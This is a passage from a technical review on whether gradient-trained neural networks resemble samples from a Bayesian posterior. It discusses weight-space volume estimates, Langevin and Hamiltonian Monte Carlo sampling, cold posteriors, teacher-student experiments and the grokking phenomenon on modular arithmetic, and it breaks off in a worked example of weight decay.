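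A smaller gap in accuracy may not mean a smaller divergence. Pakman and colleagues found that the test accuracies of the fitting networks cluster more tightly around the peak as the training set grows. A network 13.5 points above the peak with 600 images could therefore be rarer among the fitting networks than one 30.2 points above it with 30 images. The experiment can't show which is rarer, because both lie outside the ten-point range that the walk covered.

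### Why the studies disagree

Yang and colleagues found sampling ahead with 250 images of digits, while Pakman and colleagues found it 16.6 points behind full-batch gradient descent with 300. The amount of data can't fully explain this difference. Pakman and colleagues' base network had about 200 times as many weights, so network size may matter more than the number of images.

The studies also differ in what they count as fitting the data. Zhang compared networks with the same training loss, and Yang and colleagues counted networks by training loss, while Pakman and colleagues counted every network that labels all the training images correctly. Gradient training can keep lowering the loss after the labels are right, which tends to move the decision boundary away from the training images. Comparing networks at equal loss removes much of that advantage, but probably not all of it, since Peleg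 and Hein still found SGD ahead at equal normalized loss.

The studies also disagree on how a network's depth and width affect sampling. In Zhang's spiral experiments, the most common accuracy among networks that fit the data perfectly rose with depth and fell with width, as in the theorems by Alexander and colleagues. Peleg and Hein found that depth hurt random sampling and width made little difference. In the binary networks, extra width helped slightly in five of six cases.

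### Accuracy as a stand-in for the function

All these experiments group networks by test accuracy, which is much coarser than grouping them by function. With two classes, a network can mislabel exactly 100 of 10,000 test images in more than $10^{241}$ ways, all of which give 99% accuracy.

Accuracy depends only on the function, so if training and sampling produce different distributions of accuracy, they must also produce different distributions of functions. But two methods with the same accuracy may make different mistakes. The gaps that Pakman and colleagues found are therefore good evidence of divergence in their binary networks, but if the gap closed with more data, the two methods could still find different functions, or the same functions with different frequencies.

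It is also unclear how far the result extends to ordinary networks, because the weights were binary and BinaryConnect is not standard gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues describe the work as a way to isolate basic geometric effects, not as a direct model of large-scale training.

### The volume around one trained network

Counting every network that fits isn't feasible for models with millions of weights, but researchers can estimate the volume around a single trained one. Scherlis and Belrose start from the trained weights and move in a straight line in a random direction $u$. They use binary search to find the distance $r(u)$ at which the network's outputs have changed by more than a set amount. Their measure of change is the KL divergence, which says how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over a set of inputs. For $n$ weights, the volume of this neighbourhood is

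$$V = c_n\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[r(u)^n\big],$$

where $c_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions.

The exponent makes this average very hard to estimate. In Scherlis and Belrose's smallest network, with 4,810 weights, a direction in which the distance is 10% longer contributes about $10^{199}$ times as much. Nearly all the volume can lie in rare directions that a sample of a few thousand misses. The formula is right on average, but a single estimate is very likely to be far too low, by millions of orders of magnitude in large networks. Large overestimates are extremely unlikely (the chance of being 100 orders of magnitude too high is at most $10^{-100}$), so they treat the estimates as lower bounds.

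To raise these bounds, they sample flat directions more often and correct for this. Adam's running average of squared gradients is a good guide to which directions are flat. They also weight the volume by the distribution of starting weights, because the ordinary volume can be infinite. For example, if a pixel is blank in every image, the weights attached to it can take any value without changing the output.

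This method produced the figure of one in $10^{3.6\times10^8}$ for the language model Pythia 31M, which is a factor of very roughly $10^{12}$ per weight. A formula from the same paper separates the effect of volume from that of training. Let $A$ and $B$ be two regions of weight space with low training loss, and let $\mu_0$ be the probability that a random starting draw lands in a region. Then

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{training ends in }A)}{\Pr(\text{training ends in }B)} = \log\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)} + \log\frac{\bar f(A)}{\bar f(B)} .$$

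Here $\bar f$ is the average density of training outcomes in a region, relative to the starting distribution. If training sampled from the posterior, $\bar f$ would be the same for regions that fit equally well, and the last term would be zero. That term therefore contains any divergence between the two regions. The Pythia figure estimates only $\mu_0(A)$, so it isn't evidence of divergence by itself. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating how many starting points lead to a given behaviour, which would give the optimizer probability directly.

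Their experiment on overfitting does include a rival solution. They trained an image network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, and another with an extra loss term that encouraged mistakes on a separate set of images. Both had a low training loss, but the second generalized worse and ended up with a smaller neighbourhood. Its neighbourhood was the larger of the two for much of training and became the smaller after about 30,000 steps, around when the loss on the separate set and the loss on ordinary held-out images diverged strongly. This agrees with the sampling theory, but the experiment tests only one kind of rival, and ordinary training might still miss some other solution with a larger volume.

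*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) compares networks trained on 60 MNIST images with networks trained on all 60,000, which also fit those 60. The networks trained on all the images had a test accuracy of about 98%, against 68% for the others. But they had much smaller volumes when volume was measured using the loss on the 60 images. Training on 60 images therefore finds solutions that have larger volumes but generalize worse. This supports the idea that the optimizer favors large volumes, but contradicts the idea that a large volume always means good generalization.

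The pattern also held on CIFAR-10, but not always on two simpler tasks, arithmetic modulo 97 and classifying points on a rolled-up surface. With larger training sets, training sometimes found solutions with less volume than the solutions found with even more data. This could be a divergence between gradient descent and random weight sampling, but Fan and colleagues point out that many small regions can have more total volume than a few large ones. The differences were also no bigger than the variation between random seeds.

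## Sampling the posterior of finite networks

A trained network differs from the NNGP both in method, because it uses gradient descent instead of sampling, and in width, which is finite instead of infinite. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (2018) reports that carefully tuned convolutional networks trained with SGD beat the NNGP of the same architecture by a significant margin. It stresses that it didn't test a finite network with weights drawn from its own posterior. *Predicting the outputs of finite deep neural networks trained with noisy gradients* (2020) came close to that test by using noisy training that approximates posterior sampling. Its finite convolutional networks could also beat their NNGP, and they approached it as the number of channels grew. So at least part of the gap comes from the difference in width, not from gradient descent.

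### Noisy training as a sampler

Langevin training adds two things to gradient descent on a loss $\mathcal{L}$: weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, and fresh Gaussian noise $\xi$ at each step. With learning rate $\eta$, weight decay $\lambda$ and temperature $T$, the update is

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\big(\lambda\theta + \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)\big) + \sqrt{2T\eta}\;\xi .$$

After a long enough time, and for small steps, the weights follow the distribution

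$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lambda}{2T}\|\theta\|^2 - \frac{1}{T}\mathcal{L}(\theta)\Big).$$

The first term is a Gaussian prior with variance $T/\lambda$. The second favours weights with a low loss but doesn't require a perfect fit. Lowering $T$ while keeping $T/\lambda$ fixed gives the posterior that Guess and Check samples from.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the result may depend on whether the noise is taken to zero before or after the training time is taken to infinity. Training without noise can stay in a local minimum forever, whereas a little noise eventually lets it escape, although this may take far longer than anyone can wait.

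### Why the features of a finite network adapt

A posterior favours changed hidden features if they raise the probability of the labels by a larger factor than they lower the prior probability. A linear network with one hidden layer is simple enough that both factors can be calculated.

Let the network have $n$ hidden units and divide its output by $\sqrt n$. Suppose the training inputs are uncorrelated and scaled so that, under the prior, each unit's responses to them are independent standard Gaussians. Let $y$ be the vector of labels, and let $c$ be the mean square, over the units, of the component of their responses along $y$. A random hidden layer has $c\approx1$. The prior probability of a different value is roughly

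$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac n2\,(c-1-\ln c)\Big).$$

Given the hidden layer, the random output weights produce the labels with a probability density roughly proportional to $\exp(-\|y\|^2/2c)$. A larger $c$ therefore makes the labels more probable. The product of the two expressions is largest when

$$c^2 - c = a, \qquad a = \frac{\|y\|^2}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{1+\sqrt{1+4a}}{2} .$$

With 100 examples labeled $\pm1$ and 10,000 hidden units, $a$ is 0.01 and $c$ is about 1.01, so the features barely change. As the width grows, $c$ tends to 1, its value in the NNGP. Mean-field scaling divides the output by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, so the hidden units must produce a signal $\sqrt n$ times as large to fit the same labels. At any width, $a$ is then 100 and $c$ is about 10.5.

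When the number of examples is comparable to the width, the kernel changes in many directions at once and this calculation is no longer valid. Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solved deep linear networks by averaging over the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022) derived approximate results for nonlinear networks whose width and training set grow together.

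As *Lecture notes* explains, one group of theories describes the adaptation by a single factor that rescales the NNGP kernel. If the labels are noiseless, this factor cancels out of the average prediction, $K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}Y$, and if they are noisy, it has the same effect as assuming a different amount of noise. A rescaled kernel is therefore still subject to the lower bound for sparse parities. Other theories let the kernel change shape, as *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning* (2021) does for some convolutional networks.

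Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, worked out the infinite-width posterior under mean-field scaling. For a linear network with $L$ hidden layers, uncorrelated inputs and labels scaled so that $\|y\|=1$, the strength of the kernel along the labels in layer $\ell$ is

$$c_\ell = \Big(1+\frac{\gamma_0^2\,c_L}{(T+c_L)^2}\Big)^{\ell},$$

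where $\gamma_0$ sets the strength of feature learning. With $L=1$ and $T=0$, this is the equation above with $a=\gamma_0^2$. With three hidden layers, $\gamma_0=4$ and no noise, the strengths are about 2.3, 5.3 and 12.3, so the last layer adapts most. Langevin simulations of networks with 1,024 units per layer closely matched the theory.

In a noiseless linear network, the new direction doesn't change the average prediction either, because the training data already determine which linear function the kernel returns. With noise, the average prediction does change. For one hidden layer with $\gamma_0=4$ and $T=1$, the network's average output on the training inputs reaches about 79% of the label values, compared with 50% for the fixed kernel. Nonlinear networks can gain much more, because their hidden units can learn to respond to combinations of inputs that matter for the task.

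Lauditi and colleagues obtain a feature-learning posterior by multiplying the loss by the width, although Yang and Hu had concluded that the feature-learning limit is incompatible with a Bayesian perspective. Multiplying the loss this way makes the evidence from the labels grow as fast as the prior's penalty for changing the features. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) also sharpens the likelihood in proportion to the width, and treats learned features as exponentially rare under the prior but typical once the labels are known.

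Lauditi and colleagues compared this posterior with gradient training on two classes of CIFAR-10, using networks with 5,000 hidden units. Both kinds of network learned features, and with enough training images both had a lower test loss than the NNGP kernel. With few images, feature learning could cause overfitting, and the fixed kernel did better over a small range of training set sizes. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for fully connected networks with binary inputs and mean-field scaling, infinite width alone doesn't make any more targets learnable from polynomially many examples. This is because simple enough infinite-width solutions can be compressed to polynomial width.

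### A sampled network that learns a parity

The clearest test is a task that fixed features handle badly. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, the target was the parity of 4 out of 35 bits, and the network had 512 hidden ReLU units. There are 52,360 such parities, so a fixed kernel that treats all bits alike needs at least 47,124 examples to reach an average squared error of 0.1. With 1,000 examples, its error is at least 0.98.

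The Langevin-trained network learned useful features from 1,000 examples but not from 100. Only 9 of the 512 units became strongly correlated with the parity, and these had much larger weights on the four relevant bits than on the other 31. The paper attributes this to a feedback effect: units that happen to be slightly better aligned receive larger updates, and as they reduce the error, the other units receive a weaker training signal and weight decay shrinks their weights.

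That explanation involves the training path, but the paper also calculated an approximate posterior without simulating training. The simplest version predicted that feature learning would start suddenly, but underestimated how much the test error then fell. A version that let each input bit have its own prior variance matched the learning curves closely. This suggests that the posterior itself favours the learned features, although the better match required a more flexible prior than the network's own.

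### Cold posteriors and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The first careful results on realistic networks seemed to count heavily against sampling. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) reports that averaging predictions over the posterior gave systematically worse results than a single network trained with SGD. Predictions improved when the sampler used a cold posterior, $p(\theta|S)^{1/T}$ with $T$ well below 1, which concentrates on the most probable weights. The improvement was large for a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10.

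In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) then sampled the posteriors of similar networks with far more computation. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose low points are the most probable weights. The sampler gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for many small steps, and accepts or rejects its final position. It uses gradients to move efficiently, but in the long run it samples from the exact posterior.

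Every small step requires a gradient over the whole training set, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the data. Izmailov and colleagues used 512 of Google's TPU chips. Separate runs, called chains, gave similar predictions. A standard convergence measure was close to its ideal value for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on a set of film reviews, though some weights differed greatly between chains.

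The posterior averages predicted better than standard training and better than deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks. Deep ensembles are the fairer comparison, because averaging improves predictions however the networks were obtained. Izmailov and colleagues also found little need for a cold posterior, and attributed most of its reported benefit to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. With augmentation, the usual loss no longer corresponds to a proper likelihood.

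Other explanations also concern the statistical model or the sampler:

- Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argued that common priors assume far more label noise than carefully labeled datasets contain. Cooling partly corrects this.
- *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) found a strong effect when a Gaussian approximation replaced the posterior, but only a very mild one for samplers without that restriction.
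- *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect appears only when the posterior underfits, and that a cold posterior is an ordinary posterior with a different prior and likelihood.

The cold-posterior effect is therefore weak evidence that SGD finds functions with low posterior probability. It also concerns a different posterior from the one that Guess and Check samples. Guess and Check keeps only networks that label every training example correctly, so its posterior can't underfit the training data.

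HMC did surprisingly badly on shifted inputs, such as images with added noise or blur. One possible reason is that the posterior leaves some weights, such as those attached to a pixel that is blank in every training image, as random as they were under the prior. If a corrupted image has a bright spot at that pixel, those weights add a random amount to the network's output. Gradient descent with weight decay shrinks the same weights towards zero.

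The chains also agreed less on such inputs. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) found that agreement among three of them fell from 90% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set to below 60% on some corrupted versions. Their accuracies differed by up to 8% on some corruptions. So even this large computation didn't establish what the exact posterior predicts away from the training distribution.

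### Larger networks, but nearby samples

Sampling now takes much less compute than it did then. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that it takes about as much as ordinary training, and they collect recent results for much larger networks.

| Network and task | Weights sampled | Measure | Without sampling | With sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | accuracy | 90% (ensemble) | 91% |
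| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | accuracy | 77% (ensemble) | 77% |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | test loss | 0.56 (averaged weights) | 0.31 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 218 million of 8 billion | loss on English text | 4.20 (SGD) | 4.40 |

In the two comparisons with ensembles, accuracy was almost equal, and sampling mainly improved the predicted probabilities. The sampled language model was slightly worse on English text but much better at detecting unfamiliar text.

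These results provide little evidence about whether gradient descent finds unusual functions. The compute estimate assumes that each chain has a good starting point, which ordinary optimization provides. Sommer and Rügamer also note that in such high dimensions, a chain stays in a limited region. It therefore samples around a solution that gradient descent has already found, and can't show how much posterior probability lies elsewhere. Computing full-dataset gradients isn't feasible for large datasets, so *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) adapts a fast sampler to small batches.

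### Sampled and trained networks of the same size

*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison, on a task where learning features helps a great deal. A teacher network with random weights produces noisy labels for Gaussian inputs, and a student with the same architecture learns from them. The student's prior is the distribution that the teacher's weights came from, so no method can have a lower expected squared error than the posterior average.

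The student can fit the labels with a specialized solution, in which its hidden units align with the teacher's, or an unspecialized one, in which they capture only the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function. With enough data, the specialized solution has nearly all the posterior probability and a much lower test error.

In one experiment, the networks had 200 inputs, the teacher had 100 ReLU units, and the training set had 160,000 examples. HMC and Adam both started from random weights and stalled at the unspecialized solution. The table gives their test errors as multiples of $\varepsilon$, the error of an average over many HMC samples from that solution.

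| Predictor | Test error |
|---|---|
| One HMC sample | $2\varepsilon$ |
| Adam, 100 hidden units | about $2\varepsilon$ |
| Average of five HMC samples | $1.2\varepsilon$ |
| Adam, 500 hidden units | about $1.2\varepsilon$ |

The factor of 2 arises because the teacher behaves like another random sample. The teacher and the student each differ from the average by $\varepsilon$, and the two differences add. Averaging $s$ samples reduces the student's difference to $\varepsilon/s$. A network five times as wide as the teacher seems to act like an average of five samples.

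Barbier and colleagues take this as a sign that Adam behaves like a Bayesian sampler, but the sampler it agrees with hasn't reached the posterior. When HMC started at the teacher's weights, it stayed at the specialized solution. When Adam and HMC started from random weights and the teacher's output weights were all equal, the time each needed to leave the unspecialized solution grew exponentially with the number of inputs.

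More data didn't remove the obstacle. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) predicts that for $d$ inputs and equal output weights, the posterior starts to favour specialization at about $0.22\,d^2$ examples. Adam was trained on $5\,d^2$ examples, about 23 times as many, but its training time still fitted an exponential in $d$ better than a power of $d$. With Gaussian output weights, the experiments couldn't distinguish the two. The predicted thresholds come from statistical physics methods that aren't fully rigorous, but they agree well with simulations.

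With equal output weights, the posterior favours a function that gradient training rarely finds in a reasonable time, even though both can learn features. Training gets stuck for a long time at an inferior solution, but this obstacle disappears in simpler networks. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks whose hidden units square their inputs, trained with weight decay. In its theory, all local minima of the loss are global, and gradient descent with very small steps ends where Langevin sampling does as the noise goes to zero.

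Adam and HMC didn't always stall in the same way. With tanh units, Adam's error was close to $\varepsilon$, about half that of a single HMC sample, so it found functions unusually close to the posterior average. With two hidden layers of tanh units, HMC partly recovered the teacher's first layer before it stalled, while Adam stalled earlier. However, those HMC runs had the teacher's output weights from the start and much noisier labels. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) also found that SGD and a Langevin sampler differed in how often they reached each cluster of solutions. The frequencies agreed only after a correction with an adjustable exponent.

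There seems to be no comparable experiment that runs plain gradient descent and a well-converged sampler on the same finite network to learn sparse parities or a single hidden direction. Once the Bayesian network can learn features too, the kernel lower bounds no longer separate training from sampling, but the two methods still reach different solutions, and the differences don't always favour the same method. In the teacher task, the exact posterior would generalize better than Adam. In the binary networks that Pakman and colleagues counted, gradient training was more accurate, even though hidden features could adapt under both methods. The prior is guaranteed to suit the target in the teacher task, but not for images of digits.

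## Grokking and whether training moves towards the posterior

Whether a trained network looks like a draw from the posterior can depend on when training stops. In grokking, the clearest case, a network reaches perfect training accuracy early, does little better than chance on new inputs for a long time, and then generalizes. Power and colleagues reported the effect in 2022 in small transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained on arithmetic.

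### The standard experiment

The usual task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ below a prime $p$ and must output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. It trains on a random subset of the $p^2$ possible sums and is tested on the rest. Most experiments use AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, trained 64 networks with $p=113$. All 16 networks trained on 40% of the table generalized, and their runs ended after 4,372 to 26,838 passes through the data. With 30% of the table, 11 of 16 generalized within 40,000 passes, and with 25% none did. The three training set sizes also used different random splits, so the amount of data may not be the only cause of these differences. Sixteen networks trained on random labels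 never generalized.

Opus and Lu also compared the networks' answers on the 7,661 held-out sums. In the 40% group, shortly after memorizing the training data, pairs of networks agreed on an average of 2.3% of these sums, compared with 0.9% expected from random guessing. After grokking, they agreed on every sum. The study's main test, which compared weights, failed because of a coding error, but the error doesn't affect these figures.

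### Why grokking tests the sampling theory

The posterior depends only on the prior, the training set and the definition of fitting, so it doesn't change during training. If networks fit the data at two stages of training but compute very different functions, they can't be typical posterior draws at both stages.

In the 40% group, about $10^{15{,}700}$ functions fit the training sums, and only one of them, addition, gets every other sum right. Each run first reached a wrong function and later the right one. If addition has more prior mass than all the other fitting functions together, Guess and Check would usually return it, and the memorizing networks were untypical. If the wrong functions have most of the mass, the grokked networks were untypical.

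The stopping rule therefore matters a great deal. The rule Mingard and colleagues used in 2020 would have ended training while these networks were still memorizing.

This argument requires a fixed definition of fitting the training data. The training loss keeps falling after the network classifies every training example correctly, so the fairest test compares trained and sampled networks at the same loss.

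### Slow movement towards a larger volume

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, made that comparison for one-layer transformers with $p=67$ and half of the table as training data. They used a molecular-dynamics version of the Wang-Landau method to estimate the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. To keep the volume finite, they confined each layer's weights to a range that covers what ordinary training reaches. By their figures, the estimates for addition took about 6,000 GPU hours.

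At low training loss, networks that generalize occupied the largest volume. AdamW's training loss fell quickly while its test accuracy stayed low, far below that of the largest-volume networks at the same loss. Its test accuracy then climbed until it matched theirs. The same happened for $x^2+y$, with a larger gap between AdamW and the largest-volume networks. For $x^3+xy^2+y$, neither AdamW nor the largest-volume networks ever generalized.

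This is evidence that training does not behave like posterior sampling when the network first fits the data, but does by the end of the run, at least as measured by accuracy. The measurement uses a uniform prior over a box of weights, and Zhang and colleagues chose the box by looking at trained networks. A Gaussian prior could give different volumes.

They also looked for an entropy barrier and found none. Entropy here means the logarithm of the volume, and a barrier would be a band of intermediate test accuracies with much less volume than the accuracies on either side, so a randomly moving network would rarely cross it. They explain the delay by analogy with glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to arrange themselves into a crystal. In the same way, the optimizer lowers the loss so fast that the network gets stuck in a poor arrangement. The gradients are then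 tiny, and the network takes a long time to drift to the larger region.

However, two networks with the same loss and accuracy may be in separate parts of weight space with no easy path between them, and a map with only those two coordinates wouldn't show this. The measurement shows that generalizing networks aren't rare, but it doesn't show that they are easy to reach from a memorizing network.

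Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, measured the slowdown directly on $x^2+y$. The distance the weights moved in 20 passes fell about a hundredfold during the first 100 passes and about another hundredfold by the end of training. They also split runs into copies and gave each copy slightly different noise. Copies split at the start of training drifted apart, but copies split after 100 or 1,000 passes stayed almost identical for a long time. Randomly swapping about 1% of the weights within each layer whenever the path became nearly straight shortened the delay substantially, and large random noise had a similar effect. Both interventions add random movement, which a sampler has and plain gradient descent lacks.

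Zhang and colleagues also built an optimizer, WanD, that works like their sampler but uses only the training loss. It adds noise and pushes the network away from loss levels it has already visited often. On modular addition, WanD generalized after about 2,000 steps, which is about as long as AdamW took. But with WanD, test accuracy rose almost together with training accuracy, so it avoided the early memorization. This supports the view that networks found by random exploration at a given loss tend to generalize. However, WanD isn't an exact posterior sampler, and it is sensitive to its settings and unstable near generalization.

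Measurements of complexity also provide indirect evidence. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues estimated a network's complexity in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) by removing detail from its weights, as long as the loss barely changed, and compressing the result. The compressed size rose while the network memorized and fell when it generalized. Without regularization, the size stayed high and the networks never generalized. Simple functions tend to have more prior mass, so the fall in complexity is consistent with a move towards the posterior, although they didn't measure prior mass.

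### A sudden change in the posterior itself

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, study networks after Langevin training long enough to reach the posterior. In their account, the posterior itself changes suddenly as the amount of data, the noise or the width changes, and training time plays no role.

Their main example is a target that depends on one hidden direction $w^*$ among $d$ inputs:

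$$y = w^*\!\cdot x + \epsilon\,\big((w^*\!\cdot x)^3 - 3\,w^*\!\cdot x\big) .$$

The linear part is easy to learn and the cubic part is hard. For each hidden unit with weights $w$, let $\Phi = w\cdot w^*$ be its overlap with the hidden direction. The posterior probability of $\Phi$ has the form $e^{-d\,\hat S(\Phi)}$, where $\hat S$ doesn't grow with $d$. With little data, the lowest minimum of $\hat S$ is at $\Phi=0$, so the units are not aligned with the target. As the data increase, two other minima form near $\Phi=\pm1$. When these become as deep as the one at zero, some units switch to them.

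The switch is sudden because of the factor $d$. With $d=150$, a difference of 0.1 in $\hat S$ changes the odds by a factor of $e^{15}$, or about three million. Physicists call this a first-order transition, and freezing water is an example. The first units to align reduce the remaining error, which reduces the advantage of aligning for the rest. Aligned and unaligned units therefore coexist for a while, like ice and water.

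Rubin and colleagues tested the theory on 200 networks, each trained with Langevin dynamics on 3,000 examples. As they lowered the noise, the networks began to learn the cubic part at about the noise level the theory predicted. The NNGP would need about half a million examples to learn it. This result supports the sampling theory because it shows that a finite network's posterior can by itself produce sudden generalization and learned features. It provides no evidence about whether ordinary training reaches that posterior.

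Zhang and colleagues argue that their measurement overturns the first-order account, because they found no barrier and the test accuracy of the largest-volume networks changed continuously with training loss. They add that different architectures and data probably explain the conflict. The two results may also be compatible. Rubin and colleagues vary the data or the noise, while Zhang and colleagues keep half of the table fixed and vary the training loss. Far enough past a first-order transition, the old state is no longer a separate low point, so no barrier remains. Rubin and colleagues' theory also replaces sums over training examples with averages over all inputs. This removes the gap between training and test performance, so the calculation can't describe a network that has memorized its training set.

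Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, looked for a transition in transformers trained with AdamW. They used primes up to 397 and 50 random starts for each setting, and measured how strongly the hidden representations concentrate on a few directions. The concentration rose at around 40% of the table for all sizes, and more sharply for larger primes. A simple model of a gradual change fitted much worse than a model of a true transition. It remained unclear whether the transition is first-order, because one statistic suggested that it is at the largest primes, but the networks didn't split into two distinct groups. The experiment covered only networks trained by an optimizer, so comparing training with sampling would require finding the posterior's transition for the same networks.

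*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives an account that does include barriers. It studies linear networks with a penalty on the squared weights, where training gets trapped in a poor state until the noise in SGD pushes it over a barrier. The logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate, so doubling the batch size could turn a wait of 1,000 steps into one of roughly a million. If this is right, noise eventually carries training to the states with high posterior probability, which supports the sampling theory only for very long runs. But noise from small batches can't be necessary for grokking, because Chan and colleagues observed grokking when using the full training set at every step.

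### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay in generalization to late feature learning. In the early, lazy stage, the network fits the data with its initial features, like a kernel method, and generalizes poorly if those features don't suit the task well. In the later, rich stage, the features change and the network finds a solution that generalizes better.

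Their simplest example has $D$ random inputs, a purely quadratic target and a network with one hidden layer:

$$y = \tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2, \qquad f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h_i+\frac{\epsilon}{2}h_i^2\Big), \qquad h_i = w_i\cdot x .$$

With its initial features, the network needs about $D^2/(2\epsilon)$ examples. If it can turn its weights towards $\beta$, a number roughly proportional to $D$ is enough. For $D=100$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the network needs about 10,000 examples with its initial features and perhaps a few hundred with learned ones. Grokking can occur when the number of examples is between these two amounts. The network first fits a linear function to the data, which is useless for this target, so the test error rises. Later the weights align with $\beta$ and the test error falls.

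In the experiments, a large $\alpha$ lengthened the delay and a small one removed it. With $\alpha=100$, the part of the network that $\alpha$ multiplies has to change by only 0.01 to move the output by 1, so the weights and features hardly change. Lowering $\alpha$ also worked for the one-layer transformer on modular addition, where the delay was gone at $\alpha=0.15$. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) therefore attributes grokking to a poor starting point in the lazy regime, and notes that smaller starting weights or larger targets also remove the delay.

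In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues kept $\alpha$ fixed and varied how well the labels suited the initial kernel. They ranked the patterns in the training data by how easily the kernel fits them and used one pattern at a time as the labels. The network generalized immediately with the easiest pattern, grokked with the 70th, and never generalized with the 100th.

The effect of $\alpha$ is evidence against the sampling theory. In a classification task such as modular addition, the network's answer is the class with the largest output, and multiplying all the outputs by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest. Changing $\alpha$ therefore doesn't change the prior mass of any function or the posterior that Guess and Check samples from. Yet $\alpha$ determines whether the network has generalized by a given time.

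### Why kernels fail on modular addition

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Why Do You Grok?* that the initial features are bad for this task whatever the details of the kernel. Each number has its own input unit, and the random starting weights treat all units alike, so nothing in the network marks 5 as the successor of 4. Renaming the numbers at random throughout the table would therefore leave the task exactly as hard for the network to learn. As with sparse parities, a kernel with this symmetry must do equally well on all the renamed tables, and there are too many of them for a small set of fixed features to fit.

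By the theorem, there is a constant $C$ such that a kernel with this symmetry trained on fewer than $Cp^2$ of the $p^2$ sums has an expected squared error at least half that of a predictor that always outputs zero. So the kernel needs at least a fixed share of the table to get below this error, however large $p$ is. About $p^{5/3}$ sums, up to constants and logarithms, are enough for a two-layer network with squared activations if it fits the training data with a nearly maximal margin for the size of its largest weight. For $p=113$, $p^{5/3}$ is about 2,600 of the 12,769 sums, and the share shrinks as $p$ grows.

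In experiments, the network's tangent kernel barely changed until the network had fitted the training data, then changed drastically. Starting with very small weights slowed training but removed the delay between fitting the data and generalizing, because the weights had to grow a lot before the network could fit anything, and the features changed as they grew.

The constant $C$ is unspecified, so the theorem doesn't show that 40% of the table is too little for a kernel. The theorem also bounds only the squared error, and Mohamadi and colleagues leave a bound on accuracy as an open problem. They prove that suitable low-weight networks exist and generalize, but the evidence that gradient descent finds them comes from experiments that used a small penalty on the largest weight.

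The implications for sampling depend on which posterior training is compared with. The NNGP, which gives the infinite-width posterior, has the same symmetry, so the lower bound also applies to its average prediction. Training starts out close to this posterior and then moves away from it, which counts against the infinite-width form of the sampling theory. However, training moves towards the finite network's own posterior, according to volume measurements by Zhang and colleagues.

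### A fast fit, then a slow fall in the norm

Weight decay offers another explanation. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, study gradient descent with very small steps on a training loss $F$ with weight decay $\lambda$:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla F(w) - \lambda w .$$

They prove that when the weight decay $\lambda$ is small, training has two phases. In the first, the weights move almost as they would without weight decay, until they reach a minimum of the loss. In an overparameterized network, such minima usually form a connected surface. In the second phase, after a time of about $1/\lambda$, the weights drift along this surface in the direction that shrinks their norm fastest. The training loss stays near zero while the network changes.

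Both phases appear even in a linear model with two weights. Suppose the only training input is $(1,0)$, with label 1, and the true weights are $(1,0)$. Training starts from weights $(0,10)$, with loss $\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2$ and weight decay $\lambda=0.001$. The training example constrains $w_1$ but not $w_2$, so only weight decay changes $w_2$, and $w_2 = 10\,e^{-\lambda t}$.

| Time | Squared error on the training input | $w_2$ | Squared error on the test input $(1,1)$ |
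|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 81 |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 9.9 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 3.7 | 13.5 |
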